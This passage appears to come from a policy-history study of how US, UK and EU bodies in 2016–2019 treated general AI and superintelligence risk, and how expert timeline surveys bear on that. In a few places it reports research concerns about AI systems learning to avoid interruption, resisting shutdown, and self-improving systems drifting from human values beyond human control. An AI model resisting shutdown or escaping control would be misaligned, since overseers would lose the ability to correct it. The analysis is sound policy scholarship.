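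The MPs concluded that the UK was "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI", citing the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as examples. They were proud of a research community that had formed partly out of concern about a danger on which they reached no conclusion. Committees have to condense what witnesses say, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead. But the report does not mention that Cotton-Barratt had asked for research on superhuman systems, or that any witness had estimated when they might arrive.

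The report included some research on keeping control of AI, but as an ordinary safety topic. In June 2016 the press reported that Google DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. A system that learns from rewards may lose some of them whenever somebody stops it, so it can learn behaviour that makes stopping it less likely. This is a small version of the problem that worried Bostrom. The MPs put the kill switch work in a section on checking that software works as intended, next to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and did not connect it with general AI.

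Three of them had visited DeepMind that month and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Their note of the visit lists the history of AI, AlphaGo, health care, ethics and safety as topics, but not general AI.

### Was the question within the inquiry's remit?

Long-term risk was within the scope of the MPs' inquiry, which set out to examine AI "in the round", including "prospective problems, and adverse consequences" that might need prevention. The MPs had also complained that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to have much influence on them, which is a reason to look at general AI early.

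Several practical choices nevertheless directed the inquiry towards existing systems. The call for evidence asked about jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Karran (2016) followed that list of topics in *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a submission on behalf of the group Transpolitica. The MPs' working definition of AI, taken from Transpolitica's evidence, describes software that "specializes in a single area or task" and so excludes general AI.

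The membership of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also changed, with Blackwood leaving the chair in July. Five members met on 13 September and agreed all 99 paragraphs of the report. Blackwood, Stringer and Dowd, who had asked most of the questions about general AI, were not among them. The minutes do not record why general AI got so little space.

The MPs described the risk in Hawking's words but did not base any policy on it, and unlike the NSTC, they gave no reason for this. This is a weak form of deferral. Their position is hard to test because it contains no forecast or policy claim that could turn out to be wrong.

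### What they asked the government to do

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes and two allied groups had suggested that the UK set up a commission on AI like Warnock's. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would study the implications of "recent and potential developments in AI" and advise ministers on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Those terms were wide enough to include superintelligence, which would have been relevant to any advice on limiting AI's progress. But the recommendation did not mention general AI, so the commission could also have ignored it.

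The committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but said scrutiny had to begin at once. This applied to all AI, so the committee did not single out general AI for delay. Tania Mathias, who chaired the committee after Blackwood, did mention the distant future when she presented the report to the press. According to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, she said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, but that science fiction was "slowly becoming science fact". Like the witnesses in May, she discussed advanced AI through films, which made it easy to treat as entertainment.

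### How ministers and officials responded

The government said little about risk of any kind to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry, and the committee found its engagement "less than wholehearted". The government's first submission listed the experts and institutions who were discussing the effects of AI, but did not include the government. When the MPs asked what part ministers would play, the department replied that government had a role in "managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". Taken literally, that includes superintelligence, but it does not commit anyone to looking for risks before they appear.

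The government had already declined to support new rules for autonomous weapons, a much nearer problem. It told a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that, given the uncertainties in the debate, it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation". It considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Since ministers would not make new rules for weapons that armies were already developing, they were unlikely to make them for machines that Jennings thought no one present would live to see.

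None of the MPs' formal recommendations mentioned general AI, so the government could answer all of them without taking a position on it. The government replied in January 2017, and the Royal Society (2017) welcomed its indication that ministers would "draw on expertise" to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI and machine learning. The Alan Turing Institute had already written to the committee about the proposed commission, in a letter that the UK Parliament dates to 21 October 2016, nine days after the committee's report came out.

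The Government Office for Science's November 2016 introduction to AI covered a narrower subject, the use of AI in decision making. Civil servants writing on that subject did not have to decide whether superintelligence was a danger, so the paper is not evidence that they considered the question and chose to defer it.

### The House of Lords in 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in June 2017, also had a broad remit, "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". This was broad enough to include general AI, but the peers narrowed the subject through their definition of AI. Their recommendations about "AI" therefore applied to narrow AI by default, and a minister could accept them without taking a view on what should happen if general AI arrived.

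The UK finding that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI is closest to the argument that general AI is remote. However, it describes the past and, like the NSTC's similar remark about "little headway", is not a forecast.

The peers knew about the warnings over AI. *AI*, an article on the inquiry published by the Society for Computers and Law, sets the report in the context of Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Hawking's that it "could spell the end of the human race", alongside more cheerful opinions from two technology executives. This presents worry about superintelligence as one side of a public quarrel between optimists and pessimists. When the report came out, the committee's main message was that the UK could lead the world by putting ethics at the centre of AI's development, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical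 AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

The ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the report "well-informed" in their covering letter to Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman. According to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), the government's response was broadly supportive. It made a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council jointly responsible for the government's "Grand Challenge" on AI and data, which aimed to make the UK a global leader in AI.

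When peers debated the report that November, the minister described a similar programme. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), he listed Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's independent review of AI, published in October 2017; the industrial strategy of the following month; and the chairmanship of the new council. The UK now had several institutions that could have studied general AI if ministers had asked them to. Peers did not hold a debate named after the subject until January 2026, when they held the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026).

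## How did the EU move from a warning to a record of disagreement?

The European Parliament started from a more alarming position than the NSTC or the British MPs. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, presented a draft report on robotics as rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text and steers it through. She wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that this could threaten humanity's survival and its control over AI. Less than nine months later the Parliament adopted a resolution that kept the claim that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, but dropped the date and the danger. By December 2018 the experts advising the European Commission could not agree how much of a concern such a system was.

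### Delvaux's warning

Delvaux wrote that AI might overtake people, and that if they had not prepared, they might lose control of it and "perhaps" also of their own destiny. She cited no survey or expert for the date, but her forecast was close to the NSTC's, which put general AI "at least decades" away. The NSTC concluded that the danger should have little effect on current policy, while Delvaux wrote that people needed to prepare. The two documents therefore differed less about timing than about how governments should respond to a danger a few decades away.

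Little in the rest of the draft follows from the warning, however. The warning concerned the next few decades, but Delvaux asked the Commission to propose a law on the legal questions that robotics and AI could foreseeably raise in the next 10 to 15 years. If robots later became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict, the Commission was to update the law "in due time". The research paragraph had an even shorter horizon, asking for programmes with a mechanism for "short-term verification" of their results. In the explanatory statement, Delvaux called for urgent action on safety, privacy, dignity and autonomy but did not mention the survival of the species again.

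The measures closest to the warning are in an annexed charter for robot designers. Under the charter, designers should build in "kill switches" and give robots a model of which actions are reversible and how to reverse them, so that a user can undo a mistake. These precautions are sensible for a care robot or a driverless car, but they assume that the machine will not resist being stopped, which Bostrom questioned for very capable systems.

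CNN (2016) nevertheless quoted the warning that June, in a story mainly about how robots might have to pay taxes.

### Who changed the wording

Members of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed changes to the sentence in October 2016. The European Parliament's list of amendments contains five such changes, including one from Delvaux herself.

| Version | When AI might surpass human intellect | Danger to human control and survival |
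|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | "within the space of a few decades" | Stated, if people do not prepare |
| Amendment by Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Removes the whole sentence | Removes the whole sentence |
| Amendment by Axel Voss | Keeps "a few decades" | Removes it |
| Amendment by Angel Dzhambazki | Keeps "a few decades" | Keeps it, "at some future point", if people do not monitor AI closely |
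| Amendment by Notis Marias | Keeps "a few decades", but adds "to some degree" | Keeps it |
| Amendment by Delvaux | "in a long-term perspective" | Keeps it |
| Committee report, January 2017 | "in the long-term" | Absent |
| Resolution, February 2017 | "in the long-term" | Absent |

No single amendment produced the final sentence. Its wording on timing is close to Delvaux's proposal, which gave up the date but kept the warning. Like the version from Voss, a German Christian Democrat, it doesn't mention danger, but Voss had kept the date. The committee's text dropped both the date and the warning. Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to say nothing on the subject and got most of what they wanted. The amendments carry no explanations, so they don't show why members wanted these changes.

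The date and the danger were separate claims, and a member could reasonably have doubted either. Thinking "a few decades" too precise was no reason to drop the point about control, since a machine that surpasses human intellect in a hundred years could be as hard to restrain as one that does so in thirty. The committee removed the warning about control as well, which left a statement that mentioned no consequences and that a reader could take as good news.

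Some members wanted more on the subject. Marias, a Greek member, proposed a recital that cited Stephen Hawking's objections to the technology, but it is not in the final text. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*, Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, proposed a recital about a long-term trend towards machines "with the capacity to think and make decisions independently", which would bring both economic advantages and concerns for society. The committee accepted it almost word for word, but described the machines as having the capacity "to be trained".

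The committee also cut other speculation. Delvaux's draft had promised "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and the committee deleted that promise along with the threat to survival. She had also written that Asimov's laws of robotics applied to designers "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". Two centre-right members, Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, proposed dropping the clause about self-awareness, and the committee did so. These changes suggest that members disliked grand claims about the distant future in general. Members who only wanted to reassure the public or protect industry would have had little reason to delete the promise of prosperity.

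Concern for industry did play a part, though. The committee's version adds several assurances that the rules would not stifle innovation or affect research, and a sentence about the end of the species fits badly with this effort to reassure robot manufacturers. Dzhambazki wanted the text to warn against "over-regulation at a too early stage".

The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). On 12 January, Euronews (2017) still described it as raising the question of whether AI could overtake human intelligence "within the next few decades". The version that went to the full Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), says only that this is possible in the long term. In an interview that month, Delvaux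 still warned that without rules such as a kill switch, humanity could face an "apocalyptic scenario" in which robots turn on their masters.

### The vote in February 2017

The full Parliament left the softened sentence unchanged. Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's records, lists the recorded votes on individual parts of the report, and none of them concerns this sentence. Several concern the recitals on jobs and inequality. The Parliament removed a recital that had raised the idea of taxing the work of robots to help pay for retraining people who lost their jobs.

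After the vote, Delvaux said she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. As the headline suggests, the main dispute was about income and work. Superintelligence was no longer in dispute because the committee had already settled the wording.

Sources differ on the final count. The European Parliament's summary gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. Agence Europe gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, as does EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017). The totals, 609 and 604, are close, so the difference is mostly in the abstentions. On either count, the resolution passed by more than three to one among those voting for or against, and the discrepancy does not affect the discussion of general AI.

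### A weaker warning with stronger requests

The wording of one recital gives a misleading impression of the resolution, because the European Parliament also strengthened its demands. The adopted text includes a paragraph, absent from Delvaux's draft, in which the Parliament considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Taken literally, this demand covers a superintelligent machine as well as a warehouse robot.

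The research request changed too. Instead of asking for research on short-term verification, the Parliament called on the Commission and the member states to stimulate research into "the possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI, and to start a structured public dialogue on the consequences as soon as possible. It also wanted safety evaluations, in line with the precautionary principle, before new technologies moved from research to the market. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty about a danger does not justify failing to address it.

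Under another new paragraph, it should always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that people can understand. This idea, which was ambitious even for the systems of 2017, was Delvaux's own, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*.

The resolution therefore resembles the NSTC's report more than the change in the recital suggests. Both describe the danger with restraint and request research on long-term risks. But the Parliament, unlike the NSTC, did not argue for its restraint. Members never wrote that general AI was too remote, that experts disagreed, or that rules for existing robots would be enough. They deleted the reason for preparing but kept or added some of the preparations.

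This made the requests easier to narrow later. One recital said that humans must keep control "at all times", but the text did not mention machines that might escape that control. The next recital, proposed by the Green member Max Andersson, asked for human control and verification in automated decisions by businesses, courts and public authorities. A Commission official who read both could easily have concluded that "control" meant a person checking a computer's decision about a loan or a benefit.

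### From the Parliament to the Commission's experts

The European Commission set out its own approach in communications of April and December 2018. Its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence summarised the approach as three pillars: more public and private investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. General AI was not a pillar, although the ethical framework could have included it.

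In March 2018 another advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, had proposed nine principles for AI, based on the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. They included human dignity, responsibility, privacy and sustainability. These principles are too general to include or exclude superintelligence, so a reader has to work out what they would require of it.

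The HLEG took its own principles from AI4People, a project led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People had sorted those nine principles and 36 others under four headings: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be fair. It then added a fifth, that AI should be explicable. One of its sources was the Asilomar AI Principles, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, under which AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The HLEG kept nothing of this provision under its five headings. The closest line, under autonomy, is about freedom from "subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", which the group explained in terms of a consumer's right to opt out.

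The HLEG's members were unlikely to agree about superintelligence. They included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had long worried that engineers might create machines able to suffer. Floridi, another member, had argued in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Other members came from companies and industry associations whose business was narrow AI.

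### What the December 2018 draft said

The draft guidelines end their list of "critical concerns" with a short section on potential longer-term concerns. The section opens with a notice that the subject had "proven to be highly controversial" and that HLEG members had not agreed on how far it raised concerns. The HLEG asked the public for specific input on this.

The HLEG argued that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets. Looking further ahead, it said, one could identify critical concerns that were "by their very nature speculative". Their probability might be very low "from today's perspective", but the harm could in some instances be very high. The HLEG concluded that a risk assessment should keep such concerns in view, and it called for investment in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy" about them, which means finding out more.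 It did not specify who should fund this work or how much they should spend.

The HLEG gave three examples, which raise quite different problems.

Artificial consciousness means an AI system with subjective experience. The HLEG noted that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted, but that laboratories in France, the US and Japan had said they aimed to build conscious AI. If they succeeded, they might create large amounts of suffering in machines, and people might owe some machines rights. A conscious machine would not have to be very intelligent, so this concern could arise without general AI.

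The HLEG defined an artificial moral agent as a system that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, which existing systems could not do. The danger was that such agents would make it harder to hold people responsible for what happened and would leave people with less say over their own lives. An agent might displace human judgement even if it behaved well by its own standards.

The remaining example was "unsupervised recursively self-improving" AGI, which comes closest to the intelligence explosion in the NSTC's report. The HLEG warned in a footnote that such a system might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same as it improved itself.

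Suppose that people give the first system exactly the right goals, and that each system has a 99 per cent chance of passing them on intact when it designs its successor. After 50 generations, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real process might correct its own errors, but they show why careful work by the first designers might not be enough. Those designers would not have built the later systems, and if the process was unsupervised, nobody would have inspected them.

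The HLEG limited this concern to a machine that designs its replacement. It excluded existing AI and ordinary machine learning, in which systems gradually gather experience and improve their internal models. The NSTC's 2016 research plan had proposed specific work on the same problem, but the HLEG named none. It said that work in this area should meet safety conditions and follow "the ethics of risk".

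In the draft's glossary, the HLEG defined AI as "systems designed by humans". A later generation of self-improving AI might have no human designer, so on a strict reading the definition would exclude the most worrying system in the draft. This was probably a drafting accident, since the glossary was unfinished, but it does suggest that the HLEG was thinking about existing products when it defined AI.

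### How the draft used disagreement

The HLEG recorded the disagreement and asked for resources to reduce the uncertainty behind it. Cotton-Barratt had given British MPs much the same advice two years earlier. The HLEG never advised waiting until experts agreed, so it did not make the full disagreement argument.

The HLEG said at the start of the list that its members had not agreed on how far any of the concerns were justified, including those that were not about general AI. Those were identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The draft still says what should happen for each of these four. For example, developers should let people opt out of scoring systems where possible, and the group supported the European Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons. For the long-term concerns, it asked only for attention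 and research. That may be reasonable, given how little anyone knew about the systems in question, but disagreement alone cannot explain the difference, since members disagreed about the whole list.

A better explanation is that the examples seemed remote. The HLEG wrote that all three "still seem to belong to the very distant future". It gave no date or evidence, whereas the NSTC had at least given a range of expert opinion. The phrase is also vaguer than "decades" and would fit the views of both a member who expected general AI in 2070 and one who thought it would never arrive.

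The draft is less clear about probability. The HLEG said in the main text that the probability of its scenarios might be very low, but in a footnote it defined a "black swan" as an event so rare that nobody can compute its probability scientifically. If that describes general AI, "very low" is an impression, not a measurement. The executive summary also states that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole". Nobody could have worked that out for risks of unknown probability and potentially very high harm, so the statement has to refer to the risks people already understood.

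### What survived in the final version

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a paragraph on longer-term concerns but made it shorter and less specific. The HLEG still mentioned black swans and observed that AI was limited to particular domains and that one could imagine serious concerns further ahead. But it dropped the notice about controversy and the request to invest resources in reducing uncertainty, and called instead for regular assessments of these topics.

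This reduced what the group asked for, because an assessment can only review knowledge that research has already produced. A yearly assessment of self-improving AI would have contained little if nobody had funded research on it.

The three detailed footnotes also disappeared, and with them the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values. According to the single footnote that replaced them, some people regarded general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) as long-term concerns, while "many others" considered them unrealistic. In December, a notice above the section had recorded that HLEG members could not agree how far the scenarios raised concerns. By April, the disagreement had moved to the footnote and was about whether the scenarios were realistic.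 The words "some" and "many others" suggest that the sceptics were in the majority, but the HLEG gave no count.

Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* the same month, calling them lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He complained that they ignored long-term risks, although he also thought them the best available anywhere. By his account, he and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. One of their proposals concerned AI that people could no longer understand or control. Members from industry, and others who wanted a positive vision, objected to the phrase "red lines", and the guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

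Metzinger's account is one participant's version, and he had lost the argument. It is too strong to say that the guidelines ignored long-term risks, since they contain a paragraph about them. But his account fits the changes in the text, where each version recommended less than the one before. It also offers an explanation besides honest scientific doubt, which is that a company selling narrow AI has little to gain from a document that associates its products with the loss of human control, however likely its engineers think that loss is.

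The public consultation let the HLEG test opinion outside the group, since it had asked for comments on exactly this section. However, the more than 500 comments covered the whole draft, and people who choose to answer a consultation are not a sample of expert opinion. Their comments could supply arguments, but the number of comments could not settle whether self-improving AI was realistic.

In June 2019 the HLEG published its other main paper, which made 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The group called for rules proportionate to risk and a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Scoring had been on the same list of disputed concerns as general AI in December 2018, so members' disagreement then did not prevent a firm recommendation six months later.

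### The three approaches compared

The EU documents differ from the American and British ones mainly in how openly they show a change of mind. The NSTC published only its conclusion, and the Commons committee gave no reasons. Anyone can compare the EU drafts with the final versions and see what each institution took out.

| Document | Argument for deferral | Action attached | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
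| US: National Science and Technology Council report, 2016 | Remoteness and coverage | Attack present risks, fund research on longer-term challenges, pay "some attention" to superintelligence | Government report, creates no legal duties |
| UK: House of Commons committee report, 2016 | None stated; notes a continuing debate about whether and when general AI will arrive | None specific to general AI; a standing commission on AI could have studied it | Parliamentary committee report |
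| UK: House of Lords committee report, 2018 | Close to remoteness; "AI" means narrow AI by default | None specific to general AI | Parliamentary committee report |
| EU: European Parliament resolution, 2017 | None stated; moves the prospect to "the long-term" | Research into long-term risks, public dialogue, human control at all times | Non-binding request to the Commission |
| EU: HLEG draft guidelines, 2018 | Remoteness, with disagreement on record | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Outside expert advice, working draft |
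| EU: HLEG final guidelines, 2019 | Disagreement, in a footnote | Regular assessments | Outside expert advice, non-binding |

Of the documents in the table, the NSTC's report had the most official backing and argues most fully for deferral. The HLEG's draft describes the danger in the most technical detail but had the least authority. None of the institutions with the power to act explained how people might lose control of a general AI system.

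Corinne Cath and four co-authors at the Oxford Internet Institute compared the White House report, the Commons report and the European Parliament's draft in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2018). They found that all three covered a range of ethical, social and economic topics adequately, but none offered an overarching political vision or a long-term strategy for developing a good society with AI. Their criticism was about what governments wanted AI to do for society, and a government could have answered it fully without mentioning superintelligence. Still, the lack of a long-term strategy helps explain why superintelligence was so easy to drop. The Parliament's only long-term plan for AI in 2016 was a law for the next 10 to 15 years, and a danger "a few decades" away fell outside that period.

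## Was there an expert consensus that general AI was decades away?

In 2016 most experts expected general AI to take decades, but they did not agree that an earlier arrival was very unlikely. In surveys from around that time, estimates of the chance of something like general AI by 2036 ranged from a fraction of 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, depending on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question. A government that defers a risk because it is remote relies more on early arrival being unlikely than on the typical forecast, so that was the part of the argument that most needed evidence.

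### What the American report said about forecasting

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) made the strongest official claims about timing. In its covering letter, it called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, and in the main text it reported a private-sector consensus that general AI was "at least decades" away. "Private-sector" presumably meant everyone outside government, since many of the experts worked at universities.

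Later in its report, the NSTC described a survey of AI researchers. Eighty per cent believed that human-level general AI would arrive eventually, and half thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That year was 24 years away, so the survey fits "decades". It fits the covering letter much less well, because someone who thinks general AI is at least 50 per cent likely by 2040 will seldom think it very unlikely by 2036. The NSTC called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" but did not explain the much greater confidence expressed in the letter.

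In a footnote on the same page, the NSTC gave reasons to distrust any long-range forecast. One large review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years found that those for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which were that general AI would arrive "in the next 20 years". The letter's forecast was also for 20 years ahead, so the coin-flip finding applied to it too.

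Past over-optimism about general AI is a good reason to lower the odds of an early date, but it cannot show that the odds are negligible. Sceptics who said in 1960 or 1990 that general AI would not arrive within 20 years were right, and the enthusiasts were wrong. But if someone repeats the sceptics' forecast every year, it will start being wrong 20 years before general AI arrives, and its earlier successes will not help anyone tell when that point has come.

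Leading researchers also told officials that there was "no clear path toward General AI". This was evidence that general AI was far off, because people who don't know how to build something are unlikely to finish it soon, but it also made it hard to estimate how long general AI would take.

President Obama gave a different reason for calm in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted. He spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", and thought it prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing, so that future generations would see it coming and work out what to do. The NSTC likewise recommended that its AI subcommittee monitor milestones and report to senior officials. A government does not need an accurate forecast if the warning signs are clear and early enough. However, the NSTC noted that monitoring might become harder if competition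 made commercial laboratories more secretive.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), the survey the NSTC cited, was by two philosophers at Oxford. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, before most of the deep learning breakthroughs that impressed officials. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

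Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Such a machine would not have to cover the full range of cognitive tasks, as the NSTC's general AI must, but it might need a body for some jobs, which the NSTC did not require. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science.

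The table shows the median answers, so half of the respondents gave an earlier year and half a later one. The last column gives the estimated chance by 2036, when the covering letter's 20 years end.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Estimated chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
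| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The estimates come from drawing a straight line between the 10 per cent and 50 per cent dates. For all respondents, the chance rises by 40 percentage points over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040. By 2036, 14 of those years have passed, so the chance is 10 + 40 × 14/18, or about 41 per cent. For the most-cited authors, the same rise takes the 26 years from 2024 to 2050, so the chance by 2036 is 10 + 40 × 12/26, or about 28 per cent, and few people would describe either figure as "very unlikely".

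This method has weaknesses. Nobody in the survey gave a probability for 2036, and a real forecast might not rise in a straight line. The medians also come from separate questions, so the line does not represent any one person's opinion. Müller and Bostrom left out respondents who ticked "never" (only seven for the 50 per cent question), and counting them would have made the typical dates slightly later.

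Even without assuming a straight line, about half of the respondents in every group thought the chance would reach 10 per cent by 2024 at the latest, which means they put it at 10 per cent or more by 2036. On this evidence, the covering letter is defensible only if "very unlikely" can describe a chance of 10 per cent or more.

A bigger problem is that people who had chosen to work on general AI were more likely to reply. Of those surveyed from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65 per cent answered, compared with 29 per cent of the most-cited authors. They made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and their median dates for a 10 and a 50 per cent chance are the same as those for the whole survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and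 got three more answers. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their colleagues on average, but three answers are too few to correct for bias.

The most-cited authors are the best guide to expert opinion in this survey, although there were only 29 of them. Sources report different dates for this group. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a research project that studies the future of AI, follows Bostrom's 2014 book in reporting the same dates for them as for the whole sample. Using those dates would raise the estimate for 2036 to 41 per cent. The survey paper reports the group's answers in more detail and gives later dates, which are more favourable to the NSTC.

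### The evidence for a longer wait

The computer scientist Toby Walsh suspected that enthusiasts for general AI had skewed the results, so he asked a broader group the same question in January and February 2017. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) reports answers from 200 authors at two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The AI experts' median date was 2035 for a 10 per cent chance and 2061 for a 50 per cent chance. The robotics experts' median dates were 2033 and 2065. The same straight-line method gives a chance by 2036 of about 12 per cent for the AI experts and 14 per cent for the robotics experts.

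This is the best support for the covering letter in any survey from those years that used a definition close to Müller and Bostrom's. Walsh also questioned readers of a news website, who gave a median of 2039 for an even chance, close to the date in the survey the NSTC had cited. The NSTC could not have used Walsh's results, which came out months after its report, but they suggest that its officials' view of what ordinary AI researchers thought was more accurate than the results of the survey they quoted.

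Oren Etzioni, who had told the White House workshop that there was ample time, ran his own survey in March 2016. According to Walsh, Etzioni wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 per cent chose "never".

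Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which might come well after general AI. His respondents also had to choose one period rather than give probabilities. Someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would reasonably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would someone who saw no chance. The survey therefore shows what most Fellows thought most likely, but not whether they considered an early arrival very unlikely.

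One of those who chose "more than 25 years" was Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had warned about losing control of AI. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had taken such answers to mean that respondents saw no threat. They argued that his results were consistent with Müller and Bostrom's, because more than half of the most-cited authors in that survey had also put a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. They added that Bostrom himself thought the surveyed dates too early. Russell and Bostrom accepted that general AI was probably remote but rejected the conclusion that governments could ignore it. Dafoe and Russell compared this conclusion to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades off.

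They also recalled an expert who was too pessimistic. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A single example proves little about AI, but it balances the NSTC's example of Herbert Simon, whose predicted date for computers winning at chess was 30 years too early.

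Professional bodies were more sceptical than Dafoe and Russell in their written responses to the White House, some of which MIRI collected. Stephen Smith wrote for the AAAI that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligent AI. He thought successes such as AlphaGo had misled people into thinking AI had general intelligence. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that superhuman, broadly intelligent behaviour was "decades away and might never be realized". The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, considered general AI unlikely in the near term.

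These statements are some evidence of expert opinion because the two societies represented many of the people working in the field. But individual officers wrote them as summaries of members' opinions, and neither officer gave a probability. Smith and Koenig were also writing about superintelligence rather than general AI, so a researcher could have agreed with both and still expected general AI in the 2030s.

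Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report in September 2016, and the NSTC cited it. The panel of 17, which included Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. But the panel was writing about life in 2030, six years before the covering letter's 20-year period ends, and "not imminent" is a much weaker claim than "very unlikely within 20 years".

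Individual researchers also agreed with the NSTC. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the report "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", the point at which machines rapidly surpass people. He described progress on general AI as disappointing, "with no sign that this will improve in the foreseeable future". Many people who had spent their careers in the field shared this opinion, and their low expectations had a reasonable basis, because AI research had fallen short of its supporters' hopes several times.

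Respondents to an earlier survey were even more sceptical. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41 per cent of the 123 respondents said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said "never". Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much higher bar than carrying out most professions, and deep learning had not yet had its main successes, but these answers show that informed people could be far from giving general AI an even chance by 2040.

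### How much the wording mattered

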